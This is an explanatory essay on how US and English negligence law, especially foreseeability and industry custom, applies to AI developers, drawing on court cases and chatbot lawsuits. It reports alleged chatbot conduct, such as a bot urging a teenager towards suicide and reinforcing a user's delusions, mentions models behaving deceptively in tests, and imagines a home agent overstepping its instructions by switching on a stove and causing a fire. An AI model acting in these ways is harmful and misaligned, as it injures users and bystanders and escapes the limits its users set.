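# Foreseeability and industry custom in judging an AI developer's duty of care

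## What someone suing an AI developer for negligence must prove

Negligence is the branch of American tort law, the law of private lawsuits over wrongful harm, that makes people and companies pay for injuries they carelessly cause. A negligence claim requires neither a contract nor a statute about the activity in question, so it already applies to AI developers. A company's obligation to take care extends to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. In a 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

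Much of the argument in such a lawsuit is about foreseeability and industry custom. Foreseeability is whether a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated a risk of this kind of harm. Industry custom means the precautions that firms in a trade generally take. A developer that took the same precautions as its rivals will offer that as proof of care, and the plaintiff (the person suing) may answer that the whole trade was careless. Courts have long applied both concepts to hospitals and carmakers. They are harder to apply to AI models because a model's behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of text, rather than from engineers writing it line by line, and the result, as Ramakrishnan explains, is largely opaque to human understanding.

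### The five elements

The plaintiff must show that each of five things, called elements, is more likely true than not. A plaintiff who fails to prove even one element loses the case.

| Element | What the plaintiff must show | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure someone in the plaintiff's position | Judge |
| Breach | The developer did not take the care that a reasonable developer would have taken | Jury |
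| Factual cause | The injury would not have happened if the developer had taken that care | Jury |
| Proximate cause | The injury is closely enough connected to the risk that made the conduct careless | Jury |
| Injury | The plaintiff suffered harm of a kind that negligence law compensates | Jury, though the judge rules on which kinds count |

Many courts list only four, because they treat the two kinds of cause as one.

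Duty is a question of law. The judge decides it for a whole class of people and situations, and an appeal court's ruling on it binds the courts below in later cases. Breach is usually decided by the jury, which judges one company's conduct on one set of facts, and its verdict binds only the parties. If the evidence on breach or cause is so one-sided that no reasonable jury could disagree, the judge decides the point instead. In England, a judge sitting alone decides almost every negligence case, so there is rarely a split between judge and jury.

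Bodily harm and property damage count as injuries, but financial loss or emotional distress alone counts only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer after malfunctioning because of its developer's carelessness. He concludes that, under current negligence doctrine, the customer has no claim against the developer.

### A wrong dose

Suppose a woman with arthritis takes methotrexate, which arthritis patients normally take once a week. She asks her pharmacy's chatbot how often to take it, and it answers "once a day". The pharmacy licenses the chatbot's underlying model from an AI developer. The woman follows the advice, ends up in hospital with failing bone marrow, and sues the developer.

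Foreseeability first comes up when the judge decides whether the developer owed a duty of care. The judge considers, at a fairly general level, whether carelessly developing a model that answers health questions puts the people who rely on those answers at risk of physical harm. The plaintiff's particular drug and question hardly matter at this stage.

Foreseeability comes up again, in more detail, when the jury decides whether the developer breached its duty of care. The jury must weigh how likely a dosing error was, and how badly it could hurt someone, against the burden of preventing it, a comparison that lawyers call the Hand formula. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, contrasts driving at night, which is risky but not necessarily negligent, with driving at night far over the speed limit on a winding residential road. The woman's lawyers would point out that confusing weekly with daily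 methotrexate is a mistake pharmacists have long known about. The developer might reply that its model answers questions on every subject, and that no test could cover every drug.

Courts also consider industry custom when deciding whether the developer breached its duty. If competing developers test their models on dosing questions, or have them check a drug reference before answering, and this developer did neither, the plaintiff has strong evidence of breach. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If no competitor does these things either, that is evidence in the developer's favour, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will win.

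To prove factual cause, the plaintiff must show that the precaution the developer carelessly omitted would have prevented her injury. She might show, for example, that a tested model would have given the weekly dose or sent her to the pharmacist. A transcript of the conversation makes this easier to prove than in many AI cases. To show how hard the link can be to establish, van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone who may never learn that a criminal used an AI system to steal their bank password.

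Proximate cause is the last element that depends on foreseeability. She should have little trouble proving it, because poisoning is exactly the harm that makes a wrong dose dangerous. If instead she ran out of tablets early because of the bad advice, drove out to buy more, and a falling tree hit her car, the chatbot's answer would still be a factual cause of her injury, since without it she would have been at home. But the risk of falling trees is not a reason for developers to take care over drug doses, so the claim would very probably fail.

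Two real lawsuits, neither yet proven, resemble this one. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*, describes a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old student who had asked ChatGPT questions he was afraid to ask elsewhere. They say that it built on their son's earlier conversations rather than answering each question in isolation. If they can prove that, it should help them show foreseeability, because a risk to one identifiable user is harder to call unexpected when his history is on record.

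### Where a case can end

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. The parties often dispute duty at this stage, before anyone has produced evidence, because duty is a question for the judge. For example, OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

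If the claim survives, the two sides enter discovery, where they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. This is when the plaintiff gets to see the AI developer's internal test results and staff messages. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if no reasonable jury could find for the opponent on the evidence collected. By this stage the plaintiff needs proof of every element. Breach can be expensive to prove because it tends to require experts on how developers train and test models.

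Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs in the worst cases will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. As early support, he cites a judge's refusal to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The ruling is weak support for a prediction about evidence, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assesses only the allegations. He worries more that the cost of collecting the proof will lower settlements or keep people from suing. He therefore proposes that when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, the behaviour alone should be enough to let a jury decide whether the developer breached its duty. The jury could still find that the developer had been careful.

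The few cases that get past summary judgment go to trial, and appeals may follow. The parties can settle at any stage. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle, and that those that reach a final judgment can take years or even decades.

In *Garcia*, a Florida mother sued Google and Character.AI, which runs role-playing chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following heavy use of one of the bots. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let the main claims go forward. According to Fathom, the negligence claim survived on the allegation that the developers knew of the product's inherent risks and so created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing it. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that the companies settled this case and four related ones in January 2026. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can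 Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court never reached the merits, so no jury decided whether Character.AI had been careless. The case does show that a negligence complaint alleging a known risk can be allowed to proceed.

The largest group of suits against OpenAI is also at an early stage. A February 2026 order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together claims from Los Angeles and San Francisco. Six months later, the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

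Litigation over social media is further along and gives some idea of how far a pleading is from a verdict. In October 2023, the judge in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) held that young users who blamed the platforms for depression, self-harm and eating disorders had adequately pleaded negligence. The ruling settled only that the law offered a remedy if the plaintiffs could prove their facts. In March 2026, nearly two and a half years later, a jury in that litigation found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports.

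Fathom doubts that, after a similar delay in an AI case, a verdict on precautions chosen years earlier would teach companies much about what reasonable care requires now, because the field would have changed completely. That concern is fair, but companies also react before verdicts. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of long litigation can itself shape companies' behavior. For now, that threat depends mostly on which claims judges have allowed to proceed.

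### Other claims, other defendants

Plaintiffs rarely rely on negligence alone. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. Negligence depends on whether the company behaved with reasonable care. Product liability depends on whether the thing sold was defective, and it applies only if a court treats an AI model as a product, which remains unsettled. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even if it took all due care. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability, which is often called strict, as a mixture of rules that ignore fault and rules that look much like negligence. Strict liability also covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They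 write that frontier AI development could conceivably join that list, but courts are very reluctant to lengthen it.

The developer, which trains and releases the model, may not be the only defendant. Another may be the deployer, which uses the model in a service, as the pharmacy did with its chatbot. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, which is one reason the current lawsuits can look simpler than later ones will. When the developer and deployer are different firms, each is responsible for its own carelessness. If the pharmacy had switched off a feature that sent dosing questions to a human pharmacist, the arthritis patient might have a better claim against the pharmacy than against the developer. The developer would then argue that the pharmacy's decision was a superseding cause, meaning a later act by someone else that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability.

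A user can be the victim or the person who causes the harm. The patient is a user and the victim, and in most states any carelessness on her part would reduce her damages. In one suit against OpenAI, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions before he killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI could owe the mother a duty of care even if she was not a customer, but the plaintiffs must still prove every element of negligence.

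Some defences can end a case before a court reaches foreseeability or custom. Section 230, a federal law, gives online services immunity for content that other people supply. According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, most tort claims would likely fail if the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that early stage.

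If a claim survives those defences, the first question is usually whether the developer owed this person a duty of care. The court must then decide how broadly to describe the harm when it asks whether the developer could have foreseen it, for example as "a wrong methotrexate dose" or as "bad medical advice". Next, it considers what the developer knew and what it would have learned through reasonable inquiry. It then looks at industry custom, meaning what AI developers generally do, and whether following that custom is good enough. Some of these questions are framed differently under product liability and strict liability, and statutes can change the answers. A lawyer can then apply the rules to the particular ways models fail, including false answers, harmful conversations, misuse and agents that go beyond their instructions.

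## Whether the developer owed the injured person a duty of care

In most negligence suits, the defendant doesn't dispute owing a duty of care. A driver plainly owes one to pedestrians, and a surgeon to patients. AI developers have more reason to dispute duty, because winning on that issue can end the lawsuit before discovery.

### A car wheel and a package of fireworks

Until the early twentieth century, a manufacturer could usually defend itself against an injured stranger's claim by showing that it had no contract with him. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court removed most of that defence in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. A wheel made of defective wood collapsed, and MacPherson was thrown from the car. Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes care to people other than its immediate buyer if its product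 is dangerous when carelessly made and the manufacturer knows that they will use it without testing it again. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) credits the case with making foreseeability central to the question of duty.

The patient who took methotrexate every day is in much the same position as MacPherson. The developer's contract is with her pharmacy rather than with her, but the developer knows that patients will act on the chatbot's answers, and few of them can check a dose themselves. Buick still had to inspect the finished car even though it had bought the wheel from another company.

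Twelve years later Cardozo used foreseeability to reject a plaintiff's claim. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a guard helping a man onto a moving train dislodged the package he was carrying. It held fireworks, which exploded, and some scales farther down the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railroad had owed her no duty over the package, because nothing about it suggested danger to someone so far away. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes care to the world at large and that liability should be limited through proximate cause, where a jury could weigh fairness and practical sense.

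The two opinions would often lead to the same result in an AI case. One suit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions before he killed his mother. Andrews would find a duty at once. Cardozo would first ask whether the people around a delusional user are foreseeably in danger, and they very likely are. The difference matters for a more distant victim, such as a motorist hit by a police car on its way to the house. Cardozo's approach lets a judge dismiss the motorist's claim as a matter of law, while Andrews would normally leave it to a jury.

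### How the states divide

American courts never settled that disagreement. Abungu sorts the states into three groups according to how their judges handle foreseeability when deciding on duty.

| Approach | Example states | Where the judge starts | How a developer could win on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed duty | Oregon | The judge takes foreseeability as given | Rarely; the argument moves to breach and proximate cause |
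| Third Restatement | Iowa, Nebraska | The judge presumes a duty | By showing a strong reason of policy or principle against one |
| Case-by-case inquiry | New York | The judge examines the parties' relationship, the kind of harm and the context | By showing that this particular injury was not foreseeable |

The Restatement (Third) of Torts is the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Under the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A judge may make an exception for a whole class of cases, as many courts have done for people who serve alcohol to guests at home, but must give a reason of policy or principle. The judge is not supposed to make an exception because the harm was hard to foresee. In line with this rule, courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider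 foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, on the view that judges often misuse it there and that juries should decide such a factual question.

The grouping is a simplification. New York's highest court, for example, has held that foreseeability alone cannot create a duty and only helps define the scope of a duty that exists on other grounds.

Abungu reports that the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in a 2011 review of the case law of every American jurisdiction, found foreseeability "nearly ubiquitous" in duty rulings and often the most important factor. Cardi also found that courts disagree about what must be foreseeable. In nearly equal numbers, they emphasise the harm, the harm to this plaintiff, the risk, or foreseeability in general. Most examine the particular injury. Some say they ask only whether the conduct created a class of risk that includes the injury, but they tend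 to consider the particulars of the injury when deciding whether it falls within that class. Only a handful consistently keep to broad categories. Courts in at least 36 jurisdictions also treat public policy as central to the decision.

Abungu thinks little has changed since then, though Kentucky and New Mexico have moved away from using foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists. Kentucky's courts did so largely because trial judges had been granting defendants summary judgment too freely. Where judges still look closely at the facts, an AI developer has the same opportunity to win summary judgment, since it can describe almost any model failure in enough detail to make it sound unprecedented.

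### California's list of factors

Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California, where a statute makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care. The plaintiff therefore starts with a duty in her favour, and the defendant must persuade the court to make an exception. The test comes from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest badly cut his hand on a cracked tap that his host had known about and had not mentioned. The California Supreme Court listed the considerations that could justify an exception:

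- the foreseeability of harm to the plaintiff
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to that injury
- the moral blame attached to the conduct
- the policy of preventing future harm
- the burden on the defendant, and the consequences for the community, of imposing a duty
- the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance

If a teenager killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, the developer would struggle to call the danger unforeseeable, because developers test how their models respond to users who mention suicide. The injury would also be certain. The developer has a better argument about how closely its conduct was connected to the death, because the final act was the teenager's own and he may have had other troubles. Moral blame would depend largely on what the company knew when it released the model.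 The developer's most serious argument is that liability could hurt the community, because a company liable for harm to every vulnerable user may train its models to avoid any conversation about despair, including conversations that help some people.

That argument is hard to win, because California courts make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them, and they apply the factors to a general category of conduct. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), a man died when his pickup hit a lorry whose driver had stopped beside a motorway to eat a snack. The California Supreme Court considered whether drivers in general should take care over where they stop beside motorways, rather than whether anyone could have foreseen that collision, and declined to exempt them. To win on duty, OpenAI would therefore need a reason to excuse developers from ordinary care towards a whole category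 of users. Its objections to the details of a particular conversation belong mostly to breach and causation.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued an early ruling on a chatbot developer's duty of care under Florida law, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The court was deciding a motion to dismiss, so the facts are those that Megan Garcia alleged.

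According to the complaint, the founders of Character Technologies had built a conversational model at Google. Google refused to release that model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees worried that users would read too much into its words. The founders left and launched Character.AI about a year later. Its bots, called Characters, imitated stuttering, appeared to be typing and often insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children of twelve.

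Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mainly to bots modelled on characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of which exchanged romantic or sexual messages with him. Within a few months he had withdrawn from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his troubles to social media. His parents confiscated his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and told one of the bots that he could come home to her right away. The bot urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

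The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and so owed him no duty. In Florida a defendant is not normally liable for someone else's suicide, but one that takes custody of a person, as a hospital does, can assume a duty to protect that person. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son and based her argument on the company's control over the app. Judge Conway observed that she had cited no authority for treating such control as equivalent to custody.

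The claim survived on another ground. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a duty arises when someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant can control the risk. The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the app's dangers. Judge Conway held that by releasing the app to the public anyway, they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, and so they owed a duty to reduce the risk or to see that others were protected from it.

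This reasoning could help many other plaintiffs because it requires neither a contract nor a special relationship. But other courts need not follow one trial judge's application of Florida law, and the reasoning depends on allegations about what the companies knew, which Garcia never had to prove because the companies settled.

The strict liability claims also required Judge Conway to decide whether Character.AI was a product. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, and they have rejected such claims over a video game and over *Dungeons & Dragons* books. They are split on whether social media platforms are products. A Florida trial court had held that Lyft's app was a product in a case where the plaintiff alleged that the app's design had distracted a driver.

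Garcia's complaint objected to what the bots had written about sex and suicide, but also to the app's failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of reporting tools, its humanlike mannerisms and the absence of any way to filter out indecent content. Judge Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in its design, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. This distinction may be hard to apply at trial because a language model's design is mainly apparent in the words it produces. A jury would have to separate the harm caused by a bot's humanlike manner from the harm caused by its messages.

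In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage lawyers to bring more cases, but warned that early victories like this one might offer false hope.

### Violence by a third party

When a chatbot user attacks someone else, the developer can also argue that the common law generally imposes no duty to protect people from a third party's violence. The main exception applies when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the attacker. The leading case on relationships with attackers is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient at a university hospital in Berkeley told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who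 knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

A plaintiff could argue that a user who confides a plan to a chatbot puts its developer in the psychologist's position. The company may store the conversation, scan it automatically and be able to close the account. But a psychologist has clinical training and a limited number of patients, while a developer may have hundreds of millions of users, many of them writing fiction or venting. The courts have also kept *Tarasoff* narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood if released. The authorities released him without a warning, and he killed a boy within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. OpenAI's argument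 that it had no duty to warn anyone about the Florida State University gunman belongs to this line of cases.

A plaintiff doesn't need to show a special relationship if the developer's own conduct helped create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The station had no relationship with that motorist, and its listeners did the reckless driving, but the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its broadcasts had foreseeably encouraged that driving. A chatbot that only receives a confession looks like the psychologist in *Tarasoff*, while one that endorses a user's belief that his mother is spying on him looks more like the radio station. A plaintiff with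 a transcript showing encouragement is therefore better placed than one who complains that the developer stayed silent.

Even so, some courts refuse to find a duty when criminals misuse a lawfully sold product. New York's highest court held in *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001) that handgun makers owed people shot with illegally obtained guns no duty of care in marketing and distribution. An analysis on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024) suggests that states could divide over AI misuse as they have over guns, which would leave a careless developer defending separate lawsuits across the country.

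### Emotional and economic loss

All of these cases involve death or bodily injury. A plaintiff who has suffered only distress or lost only money usually cannot establish a duty of care, however foreseeable the harm was. Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole".

A model might engage in sexualised conversation with a child and cause severe emotional distress, but courts recognise a duty to avoid causing emotional harm only in special situations, such as when a person watches a close relative die or narrowly escapes physical injury. A few relationships also create this duty, including the one between a mortician and a dead person's family, but the relationship between a manufacturer and a consumer rarely does. A New Jersey court held that a restaurant that served meat to vegetarians had no duty to protect them from the resulting distress.

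The rule on financial loss goes back at least to *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), another of Cardozo's opinions. A lender lost money after relying on a carelessly prepared audit report, and the court denied its negligence claim because its relationship with the accountants was not close enough. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a stock trader whose escaped parrot repeats what sound like market tips. A stranger who invests on the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader, even if the trader should have expected this to happen. A developer whose agent defrauds people is in the same legal position as the trader. Negligence law also generally does not protect people against careless imprisonment, such as when a shop's security agent wrongly locks a customer in.

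To close the gap, Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did the same thing. The child and the fraud victim could then sue, though they would still have to prove that the developer had been careless. He thinks a general duty to avoid emotional or economic harm would go much too far. It might, for example, let users sue over the grief they felt when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, which his narrower duty would not allow.

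He offers several reasons for judges to accept the new duty. Leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and those governments may have held off regulating partly because of the promises. Courts are also more willing to protect people from economic loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant's care. The developer also made the agent, so it is more closely connected to the agent than an employer is to an employee. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded outsiders, although their loss was purely economic.

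The bank case only partly supports Ramakrishnan's argument, because the judges emphasised that the bank knew, or should have known, of warning signs in that employee's past behaviour. Ramakrishnan answers that models have already behaved deceptively in tests, so the risk of fraud is foreseeable. A court might still want evidence about the particular model, as it would about a particular banker. His proposal is also weaker where a human would be liable only for something worse than carelessness. He acknowledges that judges would have to make law aggressively to hold developers liable when a model publishes someone's private information, and that this could be costly for the industry, though he thinks the case for it is compelling.

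### Treating whole categories of harm as foreseeable

Ramakrishnan wants to extend duty to new kinds of loss, while Abungu wants to make it easier to establish for personal injury. His proposal covers suits against developers over autonomous agents, which act with little or effectively no human oversight. Developers will say that such agents are inherently unpredictable. Abungu replies that developers chose designs that put performance ahead of predictability and should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability.

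He would change nothing in states like Oregon, where plaintiffs already benefit from a presumed duty. In states that follow the Third Restatement, he would let policy defeat the presumption only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a significant threat to national security. The larger change would come in states that examine each case closely, where judges would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Misalignment here means behavior that conflicts with human intentions or values.

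Suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule operations, and the agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and he dies. Under a case-by-case inquiry, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted the error because it came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and it might win summary judgment. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would find that foreseeability was satisfied because a malfunction or misalignment had caused a personal injury. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had tested the agent properly, or that the death was too far removed from anything it had done wrong.

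Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raised the main objection to this kind of reform in 2008, long before anyone proposed it for AI agents. They argued that negligence law becomes unfair if it requires people to prevent injuries they could not foresee, because nobody can reasonably plan around unknown dangers. Such a requirement would also be pointless, since people cannot take precautions against something they do not anticipate.

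Abungu's reply to the charge of unfairness is convincing. Foreseeability would remain part of breach and proximate cause, so no developer would pay for a harm that a jury found unforeseeable. He finds the argument about precautions stronger but incomplete. A broader duty would help injured people get their claims heard, and it might push developers towards general precautions, such as more transparent models, that reduce even unexpected harms. He can also draw support from his critics Esper and Keating, who want duty rules general enough to guide future conduct and object to judges taking detailed factual questions away from juries.

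In practice, the proposal would send more cases into discovery. Careful developers would bear some of the cost, since they could no longer get a weak claim dismissed for lack of a duty. The categories are also so wide that it is hard to think of an injury caused by an agent that falls outside them, which makes the proposal close to Oregon's presumption. Misuse is the most contentious of the three categories, because a judge who follows *Hamilton* may accept that criminal misuse is foreseeable and still refuse to make the manufacturer responsible for it.

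### The English answer

English law gives developers of general-purpose models more protection, at least according to *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It sets out the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, barristers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The statement does not bind any court, but courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*.

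The taskforce expects judges to extend existing precedents by analogy. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the taskforce distinguishes between developers by how specialised their systems are. A company that makes a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because such a model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that a particular one was foreseeable. The testing in question is presumably done by whoever adapts the model, since otherwise a developer could escape a duty by testing less.

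An English court might therefore decide that the methotrexate patient should seek her remedy from the pharmacy, not the developer. The taskforce thinks that a chatbot's statements will usually count as those of the business that presents it as speaking with its authority, and that the model's developer is unlikely to be making a statement to the user. To claim against the developer, she would have to argue that questions about medicines are an obvious use of a general-purpose model. An American judge applying *MacPherson* would probably accept that argument more readily.

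*AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, from Pinsent Masons, reports that the taskforce considers a developer unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's deliberate misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer had a power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The taskforce thinks liability would require more extreme circumstances the more general-purpose the system is. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a powerful model could do far more serious and widespread damage. The firm also cites *Begum v. Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a company involved in selling a ship for scrap owed a duty of care over the dangerous Bangladeshi yards where workers were likely to break it up.

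The taskforce is tougher on systems that act by themselves. Pinsent Masons reports that it considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But according to A&O Shearman's summary, the taskforce also accepts that judges may find it hard to hold providers liable for highly autonomous agents without developing the existing law. The two positions are compatible only if judges describe the "kind" of act fairly broadly. Vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, does not solve this problem. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains that the taskforce holds that it cannot apply to an AI tool, because the tool is not a legal person and so cannot itself be liable.

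## How broadly to describe the harm when asking whether it was foreseeable

Whether a harm was foreseeable often depends on how a court describes it. Abungu expects people injured by AI agents to describe the risk in general terms, and developers to describe the particular chain of events and call it too remote or novel. Both descriptions can be accurate, so the court has to choose between them, and the right choice depends on which element of negligence it is deciding.

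### One fire, four descriptions

Abungu imagines an agent that controls a home's appliances and turns on the electric stove while the resident is asleep. Suppose the resident tells the agent on a freezing night to keep the kitchen warm enough to protect the pipes. At two in the morning the boiler fails. The agent searches for another source of heat, finds that it can control the stove, and turns on a ring. A tea towel lying on the ring catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation.

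| Description of the event | Could a reasonable developer have anticipated it? | Element that calls for this much detail |
|---|---|---|
| An injury from an agent's malfunction | Yes, easily | Duty |
| A household fire started by an agent that controls appliances | Yes | Proximate cause |
| A fire started by an agent turning on a stove that nobody is watching | Very probably | Breach |
| The frozen night, the failed boiler, the search for heat, the ring and the tea towel | Almost certainly not | Factual cause |

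Courts should describe the harm most broadly when deciding on duty, although many look at the particular injury even then. A jury deciding on breach needs enough detail to identify a precaution. It might consider whether a reasonable developer would have made the agent ask before turning on anything that gets hot. The jury has to think about unattended stoves to decide that, but not about pipes or tea towels. The severity of the actual fire doesn't matter at this stage either. Abungu borrows an example from Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless, because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

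To assess proximate cause, Connecticut's highest court considered in *Tetro v. Town of Stratford* (1983) whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A household fire meets that test. According to Abungu, most American courts also consider the plaintiff's specific injury, and a claim can fail because the harm happened through an unexpected chain of events. Yet the courts ruled for the plaintiff in both cases he cites for unusual chains of events and distant victims. In one, a derailed engine ran out of control around a circular track and hit a passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

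Only factual cause depends on the exact chain of events, because the resident must show that the missing precaution would have interrupted it. Foreseeability is irrelevant to factual cause. Her lawyers will want the agent's logs to prove factual cause, and the developer's lawyers will want them to make the fire look like a freak event.

Zipursky (2009) refers to foreseeability's "triple role" and "accordion-like meaning", and counts it among the murky concepts that lead scholars to doubt whether negligence law is coherent. *Foreseeability Conventions*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that the concept has no determinate meaning in the abstract, but that courts can still apply it because lawyers, judges and juries have developed conventions for recurring kinds of case. Some of these conventions concern how generally to describe the harm. They have developed over more than a century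 for trains and cars but have hardly begun to form for AI agents, so both sides will argue by analogy to older accidents.

### A harbour fire and two lawsuits

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship moored in Sydney harbour, carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil. Morts Dock was repairing ships at a wharf 600 feet away. Its manager stopped the welding, then let it resume after making inquiries. Molten metal from the welding set fire to cotton waste floating on the oil, and the fire extensively damaged the wharf and two ships, according to H2O's open casebook page *Wagon Mound No. 1*.

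The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have expected it to foul the dock, and some had congealed on the slipways. Under an English case, *Re Polemis* (1921), that foreseeable damage was enough to make them pay for the fire as well. In *Polemis*, stevedores let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The Court of Appeal held the charterers liable even though nobody could have anticipated the spark, because the fire resulted directly from a careless act.

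The Privy Council, a London court that heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961). The judges thought it unjust that someone whose slight carelessness caused trivial foreseeable damage should pay for every direct consequence, however grave. They held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The dock company lost because the fire was not foreseeable, although the fouling was.

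That result depended on treating fouling and fire as different kinds of damage. If the judges had described the harm as damage to a wharf from spilled oil, the dock's owner would have won. They didn't explain how to tell one kind of damage from another, and lawyers have argued about it ever since.

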